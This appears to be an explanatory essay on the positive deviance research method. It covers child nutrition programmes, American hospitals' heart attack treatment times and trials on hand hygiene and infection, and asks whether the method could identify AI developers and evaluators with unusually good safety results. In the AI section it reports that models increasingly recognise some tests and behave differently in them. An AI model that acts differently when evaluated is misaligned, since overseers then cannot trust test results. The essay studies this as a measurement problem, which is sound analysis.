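# Identifying what distinguishes outlier AI organizations in safety practice

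## The positive deviance method and the question it raises about AI organizations

Positive deviance is a method for improving results across a group by learning from positive deviants, the people, teams or organizations that do much better than others facing similar constraints. Researchers find them, form hypotheses about what they do differently, test the hypotheses in a wider sample, and spread the practices that the tests support. The method comes from work on child nutrition in poor countries, and health researchers have applied it to hospitals since the early 2000s. Companies that build advanced AI models and outside organizations that test those models also differ in how they handle safety. If some of them get unusually good results, the method might show which of their practices explain those results. That depends on conditions that some hospitals have met but AI organizations may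 not.

*The Positive Deviance Approach* (Baxter and Lawton, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the word "deviance". It can refer to behaviour that departs from a norm, perhaps to the disapproval of others, or to a performer whose overall results are far from average. The method relies on the second meaning, so a positive deviant qualifies by its results, whether what it does is odd or ordinary.

### Origins in child nutrition

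Nutrition researchers were discussing the idea by 1967, when Hegsted advised colleagues to study "the reasons for nutritional success rather than nutrition failure", according to *The literature and its policy and programme implications*, a review published by the United Nations University. In 1972, Wray proposed that health workers find mothers who kept their children fed in very harsh surroundings, examine how they cared for their children, and see whether these mothers could teach others what professionals could not. Baxter and Lawton place Wray's passage within a wider reaction against experts who brought in solutions from outside.

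Wishik and Van Der Vynckt (1976), in *The use of nutritional 'positive deviants' to identify approaches for modification*, turned the suggestion into a procedure. Researchers would survey deprived populations in which families had roughly the same social and economic position, and pick out the families with a child between six months and five years old in the top quarter for height and weight. They would then study how those families obtained, stored, prepared and ate their food, and planners would use the findings to design nutrition programmes for everyone else. Wishik and Van Der Vynckt assumed that the favourable practices, though unusual, would be affordable and acceptable to the neighbours because they came from inside the community. Without the restriction to families of similar means, the top quarter might consist largely of families with more money.

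Studying the best cases also helps researchers identify causes. A researcher who studies only malnourished children cannot tell whether a habit causes malnutrition, since well-nourished children may share it. The United Nations University review illustrates this with a study by the Burmese Department of Medical Research, which covered more than 3,200 households and weighed food and breast milk in a subsample of 874. The accepted theory was that infants became malnourished because their mothers started other foods too late or gave too little. In the Burmese data, however, the best-nourished infants received fewer calories from other foods in their first six months than average or malnourished infants did, and stood out for receiving more breast milk. The review acknowledges that the extra milk could be partly a result of good growth, since larger babies suck harder and so stimulate more milk.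 Only 4 per cent of the well-nourished infants had a low birth weight, against 17.5 per cent of the average group and 36.7 per cent of the malnourished. Researchers who study successful organizations also have trouble separating the causes of success from its results.

The method became widely known in the 1990s, when the charity Save the Children used it against child malnutrition in Vietnam.

### The four stages and the community-led version

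Bradley, Curry and colleagues (2009), in *Research in action*, set out a version for health care organizations, which they had used to study how quickly American hospitals treat heart attacks. It has four stages:

1. Researchers identify the positive deviants by ranking organizations on an existing performance measure that people in the field accept. They look for consistently exceptional results.
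2. They study these organizations closely, through visits, interviews and documents, and form hypotheses about how they succeed. They record leadership and working relationships as well as specific procedures, and stop adding sites when a new one yields no new hypotheses.
3. They test the hypotheses statistically in a larger, representative sample, to see whether organizations that have a given practice also get better results.
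4. They work with professional bodies and likely adopters to spread the practices that hold up.

The third stage, testing, is the main difference between this version and ordinary admiration of successful organizations. Someone who visits an excellent hospital can make a long list of things the staff do, many of which may not affect its results. Testing shortens the list but does not usually prove cause. Baxter and Lawton note that a survey taken at a single time shows only correlation, and that an excellent team's high job satisfaction, for instance, may result from its success.

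The community-led version is closer to the method's origins in nutrition. Its steps are to define the problem, determine whether anyone has overcome it, discover their uncommon but successful strategies, and design ways for others to practise them. Members of the community run the work, often through facilitated discussions, and some projects never use data to identify the best performers. Community-led projects rarely test statistically whether the practices they find are associated with better outcomes, but people may adopt a colleague's solution more readily than an outsider's. Baxter and Lawton treat the two versions as ends of a continuum, with many projects somewhere between.

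Most published work covers only half of the method. *What methods are used to apply positive deviance within healthcare organisations* (Baxter, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 37 articles from 22 projects. The researchers mostly identified positive deviants and formed hypotheses, but seldom tested or spread those hypotheses. Few used comparison groups, and the articles scored between 2.1 and 50 per cent on a standard scale of research quality.

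Both versions assume that a solution already exists somewhere in the group. Bradley and colleagues concede that this limits discovery to what organizations can achieve with current approaches, and they recommend continued research into new ones. If every member of a group handles a problem badly, the method will find the least bad. Both versions also assume that positive deviants face constraints similar to everyone else's, since otherwise their advantage may come from something others cannot acquire. Finally, they assume that an observer can see what positive deviants do and that others can copy it. Trust between colleagues, for example, is much harder to observe and copy than a checklist.

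### Measures and fair comparisons

An outcome measure records the result that matters, such as deaths or infections, while a process measure records whether someone took a recommended step. Suppose a city's twenty public swimming pools average four serious injuries per 100,000 visits. That injury rate is an outcome measure, and the share of opening hours with a lifeguard on duty is a process measure.

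Pool A has the lowest injury rate in the city, at one per 100,000 visits, but that is about average for shallow pools used mostly by adults swimming lengths. Pool B has three injuries per 100,000 visits, while other pools with a diving tank and busloads of schoolchildren average nine. A like-for-like comparison, which allows for differences in resources, difficulty of the work and exposure to risk, makes Pool B the positive deviant despite its higher raw rate. A researcher who visits Pool B may notice that its lifeguards walk around the water instead of sitting in chairs. To learn whether this matters, the researcher needs a comparator, an ordinary or poor performer studied alongside Pool B. If lifeguards at an average pool with a diving tank also walk around, walking alone cannot explain Pool B's record.

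Serious outcomes can be rare or slow to appear, and Baxter and Lawton observe that process measures often detect differences in quality sooner. Outcome measures can also make poor care look good. Baxter and Lawton give the example of mental health units with few injuries from physical restraint. The staff may be skilled, or they may be sedating patients so heavily that they seldom need to restrain anyone. Someone has to rule out heavy sedation before judging such a unit excellent.

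The choice of comparator affects what researchers find. The trial protocol *Improving cancer prevention and control through implementing academic-local public health department partnerships* pairs the best performers with the worst. Baxter and Lawton see a drawback in this, because it may show only what separates a competent organization from a failing one. Comparing the best performers with average ones is a harder test. *A qualitative positive deviance study to explore exceptionally safe care* (Baxter, Taylor and Kellar, 2019) compared four top wards for older patients with four average ones and found that they used much the same safety practices but differed in teamwork and safety culture.

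### Developers, evaluators and safety frameworks

Developers are organizations that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Evaluators are outside organizations that test those models or examine the developers' safety measures. They include the research organization METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Evaluators depend heavily on developers. Outside evaluation typically happens when a developer opts in or pays for it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

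A safety framework is a published set of rules in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many of the rules have an "if-then" form. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security and restrict access before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first safety framework to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. Four more joined later, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025.

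For a developer, a safety outcome could be the number of serious crimes people commit with its models' help, or the number of harmful actions its models take unprompted, in either case relative to how much people use the models. For an evaluator, it could be the share of a model's dangerous flaws that the evaluator finds before release, together with its rate of false alarms. Nobody can calculate that share until the missed flaws come to light. Publishing a safety framework is a practice, so a count of published frameworks is a process measure. The relevant outcome is whether developers with strict frameworks cause less harm than similar developers with loose ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

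### The four stages applied to AI organizations

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a positive deviance study of AI organizations. A web search and three searches of the preprint server arXiv found none, though they would have missed a study that appeared only on a news site or a forum. The searches did find two related papers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses deviance in the unfavourable sense, to mean an organization growing used to breaking its own safety standards. It recommends safety teams that can delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and leaves empirical study to later work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies lessons from hazardous industries, such as giving a formal role to critics who focus on the worst case. Neither paper looks for AI organizations with better results and tries to trace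 those results to their practices.

The first obstacle to applying the method to AI organizations would be choosing the outliers. Bradley and colleagues could rank hospitals using a national patient registry. For AI, Bengio and colleagues list the severity and prevalence of emerging risks among the things that nobody yet knows how to measure well. Rules in California and the European Union now cover the reporting of serious incidents, so some data may accumulate, but reports are an unreliable measure of safety. Baxter and Lawton warn that hospital staff may report few incidents because they are afraid to. A developer that searches hard for its own failures could also look worse than one that does not. Test results, which later sections discuss, are more plentiful, but models increasingly recognize some tests and behave differently in them. Existing comparisons such as the Future of Life Institute's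 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grade developers largely on what they do and publish, so they are closer to process measures than outcome measures.

The comparison would also have to be between organizations in similar circumstances. A developer with a weak model and few users has little opportunity to cause harm. Comparisons of evaluators would have to account for access, because an evaluator that can inspect a model's inner workings should find more than one that sees only its answers.

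The second stage, close observation, requires openness. Bradley and colleagues thought the method "unlikely to produce meaningful results" among organizations that guard their practices as trade secrets, and AI developers keep a great deal secret. Some developers became more open in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that METR piloted an assessment in March in which evaluators worked inside a developer, and carried out a second in July and August with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that disputes over what the evaluators may publish followed almost immediately. A positive deviance study would also require observers to ask the same questions at ordinary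 developers and to look beyond written policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advises auditors to judge whether a company has a culture of seeking out hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents, which documents may not reveal.

The main problem at the third stage is the small number of AI developers. Bradley and colleagues surveyed 365 hospitals, whereas only twenty companies had agreed to publish a safety framework by December 2025. Suppose that one developer among twelve is a true outlier, and that an observer lists 36 useless practices, each found at only one developer. If these practices were distributed by chance, the outlier would have about three of them, and they would look like reasons for its success. In METR's comparison, all twelve frameworks included safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, so simply having these cannot explain why one developer does better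 than another. Eight set conditions for halting development and seven committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, so these practices could help explain the difference. A test would be harder still among evaluators because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, there is little consensus on how they should work, what they should cover or how they should disclose results.

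Lawmakers have begun the fourth stage, spreading practices, before anyone has completed the third, testing across developers how those practices affect outcomes. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice and a 2026 Illinois bill both provide for third-party evaluation. Acting before testing may be defensible, since Baxter and Lawton point out that accident investigators also rarely get to test their explanations before acting on them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it too soon to say in detail how early laws, including the European and Californian ones, would affect actual risks.

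## Heart attack treatment in American hospitals

The best-documented success of the positive deviance method in health care concerns how quickly American hospitals treat one kind of heart attack. In an ST-elevation heart attack, which doctors recognize from a recording of the heart's electrical activity, a clot usually blocks a coronary artery completely and the muscle beyond it starts to die. The preferred treatment is primary percutaneous coronary intervention, or primary PCI. A specialist threads a thin tube through the blood vessels to the blockage, inflates a balloon to reopen the artery, and usually leaves a mesh stent to hold it open. The time from the patient's arrival to this procedure is called the door-to-balloon time.

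National guidelines set a limit of 90 minutes. In 2004 and 2005, fewer than half of patients got treatment within it, and Bradley and colleagues report that the share had hardly changed for several years, although other measures of heart care had improved. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, every 15 minutes saved between 150 minutes and 90 means about six fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Some hospitals had already found a way to meet the limit.

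### From 35 fast hospitals to six strategies

Bradley and colleagues ranked the hospitals in a national heart attack registry by their median door-to-balloon time. About 35 had a median of 90 minutes or less over their last 50 cases. The researchers then ranked these hospitals by how much they had improved in the previous four years, and visited 11 from the top of that list. Staff at a hospital that had recently become fast could describe what they had changed. But the biggest improvers in any ranking include some that were by chance slow at the start or fast at the end.

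Researchers toured each hospital in pairs and interviewed 122 people in all, including cardiologists, nurses, ambulance staff and senior managers. They then formed hypotheses about specific procedures, such as who calls the treatment team, and about the organization, such as support from senior management, shared goals and leadership by physicians.

The survey supplied the comparators that the visits lacked. It asked about 28 strategies, and 365 randomly selected hospitals answered, usually through the director of quality improvement. Bradley and colleagues kept to questions with objective, fixed answers, which left many of their ideas about leadership and working relationships untested. They took the door-to-balloon times from a separate national source, so a hospital could not make itself look faster by how it filled in the form. They then used regression, a statistical technique that estimates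 how much each strategy contributes when the others are held at their average level. Five strategies went with shorter times:

- expecting the team to reach the catheterization laboratory, where the procedure takes place, within 20 to 30 minutes of a page (16 minutes saved)
- summoning the team on the strength of a heart recording made before arrival, while the patient is still on the way (15 minutes)
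- summoning the whole team with a single call (14 minutes)
- giving staff prompt feedback on their times (9 minutes)
- letting emergency physicians summon the team, instead of cardiologists (8 minutes)

Baxter and Lawton list a sixth, always having an attending cardiologist on site.

Most of these strategies remove a step or start it sooner. If an emergency doctor has to call a cardiologist, who then has the team called in one by one, the patient waits through every call. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a 2025 review of delays in heart attack care, reports that a hospital has an 89 per cent chance of meeting the 90-minute limit if it summons the team within 20 minutes, and a 28 per cent chance if it takes longer.

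The survey shows only correlation, and hospitals that adopt a single-call system may also have managers who push for speed in other ways. Chance is a smaller worry. Bradley and colleagues used the usual threshold, which a strategy with no effect would pass one time in twenty, so 28 such strategies would have produced one or two false positives, whereas the survey found six significant results. A causal reading is easier to believe here than in most research on organizations, because a team that arrives 15 minutes sooner shortens the measured interval by 15 minutes.

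### The national campaign

Before they had results, the researchers began discussing how to spread their findings with the American College of Cardiology, the heart specialists' professional body. These discussions led to the Door-to-Balloon Alliance, a campaign backed by 38 associations and agencies. Its single goal was for 75 per cent of patients to be treated within 90 minutes. A hospital joined when its chief executive committed to reducing door-to-balloon time. The Alliance offered all hospitals, including those that had not joined, a toolkit, online seminars, workshops and newsletters about hospitals that had succeeded. About 1,000 of the 1,400 American hospitals that performed the procedure eventually enrolled.

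*Contemporary evidence* reports a survey of 797 hospitals that had joined the campaign by June 2007. Only 30.4 per cent used at least four of the campaign's five key strategies, and 9.3 per cent used none. Keeping a cardiologist on site at all times was not one of the five. Bradley later told Ryan (2012), in *Certain Hospital Management Strategies Associated With Higher MI Survival Rates*, that only 14 per cent of hospitals had round-the-clock cover, which is expensive and impractical for many others. A practice can explain one organization's good results but be of little use to others that cannot afford it.

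By 2008 about 75 per cent of patients received treatment within 90 minutes, up from about half in 2005. This is a rise of about 25 percentage points, or about 50 per cent, though Baxter and Lawton describe it as a 25 per cent increase.

It is unclear how much of the rise the campaign caused. In the same years Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began to publish how often each hospital met the limit and to tie modest payments to performance. Physicians could also count work with the Alliance towards renewing their professional certification. Bradley and colleagues report that patients at enrolled hospitals were more likely than others to get timely treatment. That comparison could overstate the campaign's effect, because keen hospitals were probably quicker to join, or understate it, because the free toolkit could have helped hospitals outside the campaign. The organizers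 could have measured the campaign's own contribution by admitting a random half of the applicants a year early. The available evidence supports crediting the combination of tested strategies, publicity and money.

### Faster treatment without fewer deaths

In 2013 Menees and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether the extra speed had saved lives. *Too Much Emphasis on Door-to-Balloon Time?* (2013), published on CardioExchange, the journal's discussion site for cardiologists, gives the main figures. The study covered almost 100,000 admissions for primary PCI between July 2005 and June 2009. Over that period the median door-to-balloon time fell from 83 to 67 minutes, and the share of patients treated within 90 minutes rose from 59.7 to 83.1 per cent. The share of patients who died in hospital, adjusted for how ill they were, went from 5.0 to 4.7 per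 cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The expected gain was small. If the earlier estimate of six lives per 1,000 patients for every 15 minutes still applied at these shorter times, a 16-minute improvement would have lowered mortality by about 0.6 percentage points. The adjusted mortality rate fell by half that much. The data are therefore compatible with either no benefit or a modest one.

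Menees and colleagues argued that the hospital interval is only part of the time the heart muscle goes without blood. A patient may spend hours at home before calling an ambulance, and as hospitals get faster, the wait before arrival makes up more of the total. They questioned whether door-to-balloon time should remain a principal focus of performance measurement and public reporting. Krumholz, a leader of the campaign, replied that the patients had changed as the number receiving the procedure grew rapidly. A stable death rate in a changing group, he argued, is weak evidence of whether speed helps any one patient.

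*Relation between door-to-balloon times and mortality after primary percutaneous coronary intervention* (Nallamothu, Normand and colleagues, 2015) developed this reply using data on 150,116 procedures at 423 hospitals in the same registry from 2005 to 2011. The median door-to-balloon time fell from 86 minutes to 63, while adjusted in-hospital mortality rose from 4.7 to 5.3 per cent. Among patients aged 65 or older, adjusted six-month mortality rose from 12.9 to 14.4 per cent. Yet throughout the period, patients who waited less were more likely to survive. Each 10-minute reduction was associated with 8 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital. If that link were wholly causal and nothing else had changed, the 23-minute improvement would have lowered in-hospital mortality from 4.7 per cent to about 3.9.

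Nallamothu and colleagues attribute the difference to which patients the hospitals were treating. The number of patients receiving primary PCI at these hospitals grew by 55 per cent. Nallamothu said in *Resolving the Questions About Door-to-Balloon Times* (Ryan, 2014) that the share of ST-elevation patients who got the procedure instead of clot-dissolving drugs had roughly doubled. He also said that faster systems were bringing in people who would once have died before reaching the laboratory.

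This could hide a real benefit. Suppose hospitals treat 1,000 patients, of whom 50 die, while another 100 die before treatment. Hospitals then speed up. Of the original 1,000, only 40 now die. The other 100 now live long enough to be treated, and 15 of them die. The registry shows 55 deaths among 1,100 patients, which is still 5 per cent, even though total deaths have fallen from 150 to 55. Concluding from the unchanged rate that speed does not help individuals would be an ecological fallacy, the error of inferring a relationship between individuals from group averages.

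This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The mortality figures are already adjusted for the patient differences that the registry records. For the explanation to hold, the newer patients must have been sicker in ways that the registry does not record or that the adjustment handled badly. Nallamothu claimed only to have resolved the contradiction "at least partially". Several members of the team, including Bradley and Krumholz, had worked on the original study or the campaign, and so had a stake in the answer.

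The link between speed and survival in individual patients is also open to doubt, because unstable patients and those who are hard to diagnose take longer to treat and may be likelier to die however fast the hospital works. *Re-examining the effect of door-to-balloon delay on STEMI outcomes* examined this problem using records of 4,343 patients at six Australian hospitals. After balancing the groups on recorded characteristics, the study found 2.8 more deaths in hospital per 100 among patients who waited more than 90 minutes. When it also tried to allow for unrecorded differences, the estimate rose to 20.7 more per 100, but the plausible range ran from 2.6 fewer deaths to 44 more, so delay still looked harmful but with much less certainty.

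Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Annual Trends in Total Ischemic Time and One-Year Fatalities*, an analysis of 70,093 patients in a national registry between 2006 and 2013, describes a similar paradox. Delays shortened but deaths within a year did not fall, while patients became older and more often had diabetes or high blood pressure. In South Korea, both delays and deaths fell. *The Korea Acute Myocardial Infarction Registry*, a 2026 review, reports that the median door-to-balloon time fell from 72 minutes in 2008 to 60 in 2018, and that one-year mortality fell by about 39 per cent in relative terms over the registry's history. The review attributes part of the decline in mortality to milder cases, earlier arrival and more sensitive blood tests.

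Counting all heart attack patients, whatever their treatment, avoids the problem of a changing group of PCI patients. On that measure, *Twenty-Year Trends in Outcomes for Older Adults With Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that the average American hospital's 30-day mortality fell from 20.0 per cent in 1995 to 12.5 per cent in 2014. This fits Krumholz's view that care was getting better overall. The decline does not show what the campaign added, because the period begins a decade before the campaign and covers many other changes in treatment.

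### The limits of a process measure as the target

The two sides disagreed about how prominent the existing measure should be. Nallamothu argued in the American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Shows Risk of Mortality Increasing For Primary PCI* (2014) that it should remain an important measure of hospital quality. But he accepted that cardiologists needed new targets, including how long patients take to seek help after their first symptoms, and Menees and colleagues never claimed that delay was harmless.

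Door-to-balloon time suited a search for good practices because it covers only what happens after the patient arrives, so it depends closely on the hospital's own procedures. For the same reason, large improvements in it may do little to reduce the total delay before treatment. The measure also becomes less useful as hospitals improve. Once 83 per cent of patients receive treatment in time, hospitals differ less on it, and ranking them is a weaker guide to which ones others could learn from.

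A target can also cause harm that the measure does not capture. If emergency physicians summon the team based on a recording from an ambulance, they will sometimes call people in for a patient who is not having a heart attack. Menees and his co-author Gurm wanted a closer look at these false activations, and Nallamothu named reducing them as a goal. A hospital could wear out its staff while improving its door-to-balloon time.

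Even so, the campaign's target was based on data from individual patients that linked shorter delays with higher survival. No comparable data yet link AI developers' safety frameworks with reduced harm.

### Studying deaths directly

Many of the same researchers later used an outcome measure, the share of heart attack patients who die within 30 days of admission, adjusted for how ill they were. *What Distinguishes Top-Performing Hospitals in Acute Myocardial Infarction Mortality Rates?* (Curry, Spatz and colleagues, 2011) studied seven hospitals that ranked in the best 5 per cent two years running and four that ranked in the worst 5 per cent. Mortality ranged from 11.4 to 14.0 per cent in the first group and from 17.9 to 20.9 per cent in the second. The researchers interviewed 158 staff across the 11 hospitals.

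Staff at all the hospitals described clinical guidelines, rapid-response teams, checks on patients' medication and other formal measures, but none of these consistently distinguished the best hospitals from the worst. If the researchers had visited only the best hospitals, they might have recommended all of these measures.

The hospitals differed in how people worked together. At the better ones, senior managers paid for improvements and used quality data in their decisions, nurses and pharmacists challenged doctors, and staff examined mistakes to learn from them. A nurse manager at one of these hospitals began writing notes in the physicians' section of the patient record so that doctors would read them, and over the years this became standard practice. The medical director at one of the worst hospitals described a committee that tried to tick every box needed for a certificate the hospital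 could advertise. A case manager at another had seen three chief executives in seven years.

The staff who gave these descriptions knew why the researchers had come. People who learn that their hospital is among the best in the country may remember its teamwork more fondly, and people at one of the worst may look for someone to blame. Curry and colleagues thought such bias unlikely, since it had not affected what staff said about formal procedures. That is only partly reassuring, because judgements about whether departments respect each other are more open to bias than reports of whether a hospital has a rapid-response team. Differences in resources may also partly explain the hospitals' results. Six of the seven best hospitals were teaching hospitals, compared with one of the four worst, and Curry and colleagues could not examine the role of money.

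The next study, *Hospital strategies for reducing risk-standardized mortality rates in acute myocardial infarction* (Bradley, Curry and colleagues, 2012), was another survey. It drew responses from 537 hospitals and found five practices associated with lower mortality. Mortality was 0.88 percentage points lower in hospitals where both a physician and a nurse led the effort to improve heart attack care than in hospitals where only a nurse did. It was 0.84 points lower in hospitals that encouraged clinicians to solve problems creatively, 0.70 points lower in those that reviewed cases monthly with ambulance staff, 0.54 points lower in those that always had a cardiologist on site, and 0.44 points lower in those that did not use intensive care nurses to cover the catheterization laboratory.

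Average mortality at the surveyed hospitals was 15.4 per cent, according to NEJM Clinician, so each practice was associated with a death rate roughly 3 to 6 per cent lower. The savings in the first study, 8 to 16 minutes, were 9 to 18 per cent of the 90-minute limit. These time savings are proportionally larger, but the reductions in deaths can still matter more. The Commonwealth Fund, which helped pay for the research, estimated that thousands more patients a year would survive if hospitals everywhere achieved the combined reduction in mortality of over one percentage point.

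That estimate assumes that the practices cause the lower mortality, which is doubtful for some of them. When a reader asked why sharing nurses between departments would be harmful, Bradley answered that it might be a sign of scarce resources and insufficient specialization. If scarcity is the real problem, a hospital that stops sharing nurses without hiring more could be worse off. Similarly, the Commonwealth Fund's summary suggests that hospitals where only a nurse leads the effort may have an environment that discourages cooperation between professions. In the first study, it was obvious how each strategy could save time, but a monthly meeting could affect deaths over the following 30 days in many ways, and the survey could not trace any of them.

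These practices also spread slowly. *Strategies to reduce hospital 30-day risk-standardized mortality rates* (Bradley, Sipsma and colleagues, 2014) compared the answers of 72 hospitals in 2010 and 2013. Training for ambulance staff and computerized ordering of drugs and tests became much more common. Monthly reviews with ambulance staff rose only from 40 to 52 per cent of hospitals, and joint leadership by physicians and nurses from 50 to 58 per cent. In so small a sample, these two increases could be due to chance. The share of hospitals reporting that their departments did not usually coordinate well rose from 4 to 16 per cent, although this missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Medicare was by then publishing hospitals' mortality rates, so publicity alone had not been enough to spread the practices.

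Measuring culture by survey is also difficult. In a larger sample from 2013, 87 per cent of hospitals reported that they usually or always encouraged clinicians to solve problems creatively. Because so many gave the favourable answer, the question does little to separate good hospitals from ordinary ones.

### What made the first study possible

Four features of heart attack care allowed Bradley and colleagues to complete every stage of the method on door-to-balloon time:

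- **Hundreds of comparable organizations.** With a few dozen hospitals, the researchers could not have estimated the separate effects of 28 strategies.
- **A common registry.** Hospitals were already reporting the same facts about each patient to a national database, which let the researchers find the best performers before visiting anyone.
- **A frequent event.** The survey took in hospitals with as few as 12 primary PCI patients a year, and the fastest could be judged on their last 50 cases.
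- **A clock.** Every patient yields a number of minutes, whereas most patients survive and a death rate depends on the few who do not. One of the worst hospitals in the mortality study had 88 heart attack patients in two years. Three deaths more or fewer would have moved its unadjusted rate by more than three percentage points.

Hospitals also had reasons to cooperate. Bradley and colleagues note that shorter times helped patients survive and raised a hospital's standing in a competitive, profitable market where the results were public. Even so, the fast hospitals allowed visits and explained how they had shortened their times.

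## Controlled trials in child nutrition and hospital wards

The campaign to speed up heart attack treatment had no control group, so its effect is hard to separate from those of publicity and payments. Some projects in child nutrition and hospital infection compared places that ran a positive deviance programme with similar places that did not. In the fairest comparisons, places are assigned to the programme at random, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. These trials show more modest results than the before-and-after figures that made the method famous.

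### The Vietnam programme

In the 1990s Save the Children looked for poor families in rural Vietnam whose small children were well nourished. According to Baxter and Lawton, these families fed their children shrimps from the paddy fields, which was unusual, and also followed more widely accepted practices, such as preparing food hygienically. The charity taught these practices to other families. Severe malnutrition among children under three fell by 74 per cent, and the benefit lasted many years after the charity left.

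The programme grew into a standard course called Hearth, which aid organizations have since run in many countries. *Leveraging the Positive Deviance Approach to Drive Behavior Change in Noncommunicable Diseases* describes how malnourished children and their carers meet in a home over 12 days, where positively deviant mothers volunteer to cook energy-rich meals from ingredients that local families can get.

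The 74 per cent figure compares malnutrition before the programme with malnutrition after it, so it includes the effect of everything else that changed. Vietnam's economy was growing fast, and families with more money may have bought more food. Some of the fall may also have been regression to the mean, in which extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones because extremes are partly luck. A child who is severely underweight at the first weighing may just have been ill, and many such children gain weight without help. The benefit lasted, which suggests that regression to the mean is not the whole explanation, but rising incomes would also produce a lasting benefit. *Leveraging the Positive Deviance Approach* gives a larger decrease in malnutrition, 85 per cent by the end of a two-year pilot, perhaps because it relies on a different definition or a different group of children.

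### Randomised trials in child nutrition

Schroeder, Pachón and colleagues (2002), in *An integrated child nutrition intervention improved growth of younger, more malnourished children*, tested a later Save the Children programme in northern Vietnam. They chose six communes at random to receive the programme and matched them with six that did not receive it. They repeatedly weighed and measured 119 children in each group, aged 5 to 25 months at the start, for a year.

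Overall, the children in the programme did not grow significantly better than the others. The trial found a benefit only among those who were malnourished at the start and no more than 15 months old. The researchers expressed each child's weight as a Z score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that age in an international reference population. Over the first four months, these younger, malnourished children lost 0.05 points in the programme communes and 0.25 in the control communes. The difference of 0.2 points equals roughly 200 grams in a one-year-old.

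Even the children who benefited fell further behind the reference measurements. Schroeder and colleagues had expected this, because the children tended to fall further behind as they grew older. A before-and-after study of the programme communes would probably have recorded a decline, and readers might have concluded that the programme did harm. Comparison with a control group can reveal a benefit that a before-and-after study would miss, as well as expose a false one.

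The researchers had three measures of growth, many measuring dates and several ways of dividing up the children, so there were many opportunities for one large difference to appear by chance. It is still plausible that the youngest malnourished children have the most to gain from better feeding. The researchers offered two possible reasons for the lack of an overall effect. Fewer children than expected were malnourished at the start, so there was less for the programme to improve, and children in the control communes had received treatment for intestinal worms. If either explanation is right, the trial underestimated what the programme could do elsewhere, but the trial's results cannot establish whether either is right.

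Results from other countries are mixed. By 2011, 17 Hearth programmes in 12 countries had been evaluated, nine of them with only before-and-after data. Of eight that reported on children's nutritional status, five found some improvement, though it was sometimes smaller than predicted or limited to some of the children. Both randomised trials then available found that carers fed their children better. Participants everywhere said they were highly satisfied. The programmes thus seem to have changed families' behaviour more reliably than children's growth, and participants' satisfaction did not indicate which programmes worked.

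*Effectiveness of Positive Deviance Approach to Reduce Malnutrition among under Five Children* (Triatmaja, Mahmudiono and colleagues, 2023) reviews eight controlled studies, six of them randomised, with between 107 and 1,790 children each. In five of the eight, the control families received no programme. Those studies tested everything in the programme at once, including the extra meals and the attention of volunteers, so they cannot isolate the value of learning from successful neighbours. The trials in Ethiopia and Cambodia and one of two in South Africa came closer, because their control families had access to an ordinary nutrition programme.

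A more recent trial, *Effectiveness of the Positive deviance and parent facilitator training strategies*, applied the method to children and young people with cerebral palsy in a low-income country. It found a significant improvement in nutrition, but most participants came from the two existing arms of an earlier study, so allocation was not fully random. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between the groups and acknowledged a high risk of bias.

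### Hand hygiene in Brazil

Hospital staff know that clean hands prevent infections, yet Baxter and Lawton put typical compliance with hand hygiene rules at about 50 per cent. In Brazil, Marra and colleagues tried to raise compliance in a step-down unit, which treats patients who are leaving intensive care but are too ill for an ordinary ward. A second unit served as the control. *A scoping review of rebel nurse leadership* adds that the units had the same layout and 20 beds each, and that electronic counters recorded handwashing.

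Nurse managers first picked out colleagues who cleaned their hands well, and these colleagues later identified others. Twice a month, staff from different shifts met to discuss how they felt about hand hygiene, what needed to improve and who was doing it well. They made videos, shared infection figures and began comparing individual performance across shifts, which created some competition. Staff cleaned their hands nearly twice as often as before, and the unit had a significantly lower infection rate than the control unit.

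The trial had only one unit in each group, so any other difference between them, such as a new manager or an outbreak, could have affected the comparison. After three months the control unit also adopted the programme. Over the following year, hand hygiene in both units was at least double its original level and infections were significantly lower. Because the second unit improved too, the result is less likely to be explained by some peculiarity of the first. But the follow-up year had no control group, and the programme had several components, so competition and regular feedback might have worked without any positive deviants.

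### Infection and safety culture in Dallas

*Using a Positive Deviance Approach to Influence the Culture of Patient Safety* (Sreeramoju, Dura and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial at Parkland Memorial Hospital in Dallas. Three of six medical wards were randomly chosen to receive a nine-month programme, and the other three served as controls. The research team held 54 sessions in break rooms and at nursing stations, and put up boards where staff could write ideas anonymously. The team asked staff how they protected patients from infection, what stopped them from always doing so, and whether they knew anyone who overcame these barriers. About 77 per cent of the staff on the three programme wards took part. They named 12 colleagues as role models and suggested more than 210 ideas. A group that included the role models and ward managers sorted the ideas and tried to put them into practice.

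The researchers measured safety culture with a survey that covered, for example, whether staff felt free to question people with more authority and whether supervisors overlooked recurring problems. They also counted four kinds of infection that patients caught in hospital and reported them as a rate per 1,000 patient-days. A patient-day is one patient in a bed for one day.

| | Programme wards, start | Programme wards, end | Control wards, start | Control wards, end |
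|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable answers on safety culture | 68.6% | 69.3% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Invited staff who answered the survey | 46.3% | 45.8% | 32.4% | 69.6% |
| Infections per 1,000 patient-days | 5.0 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

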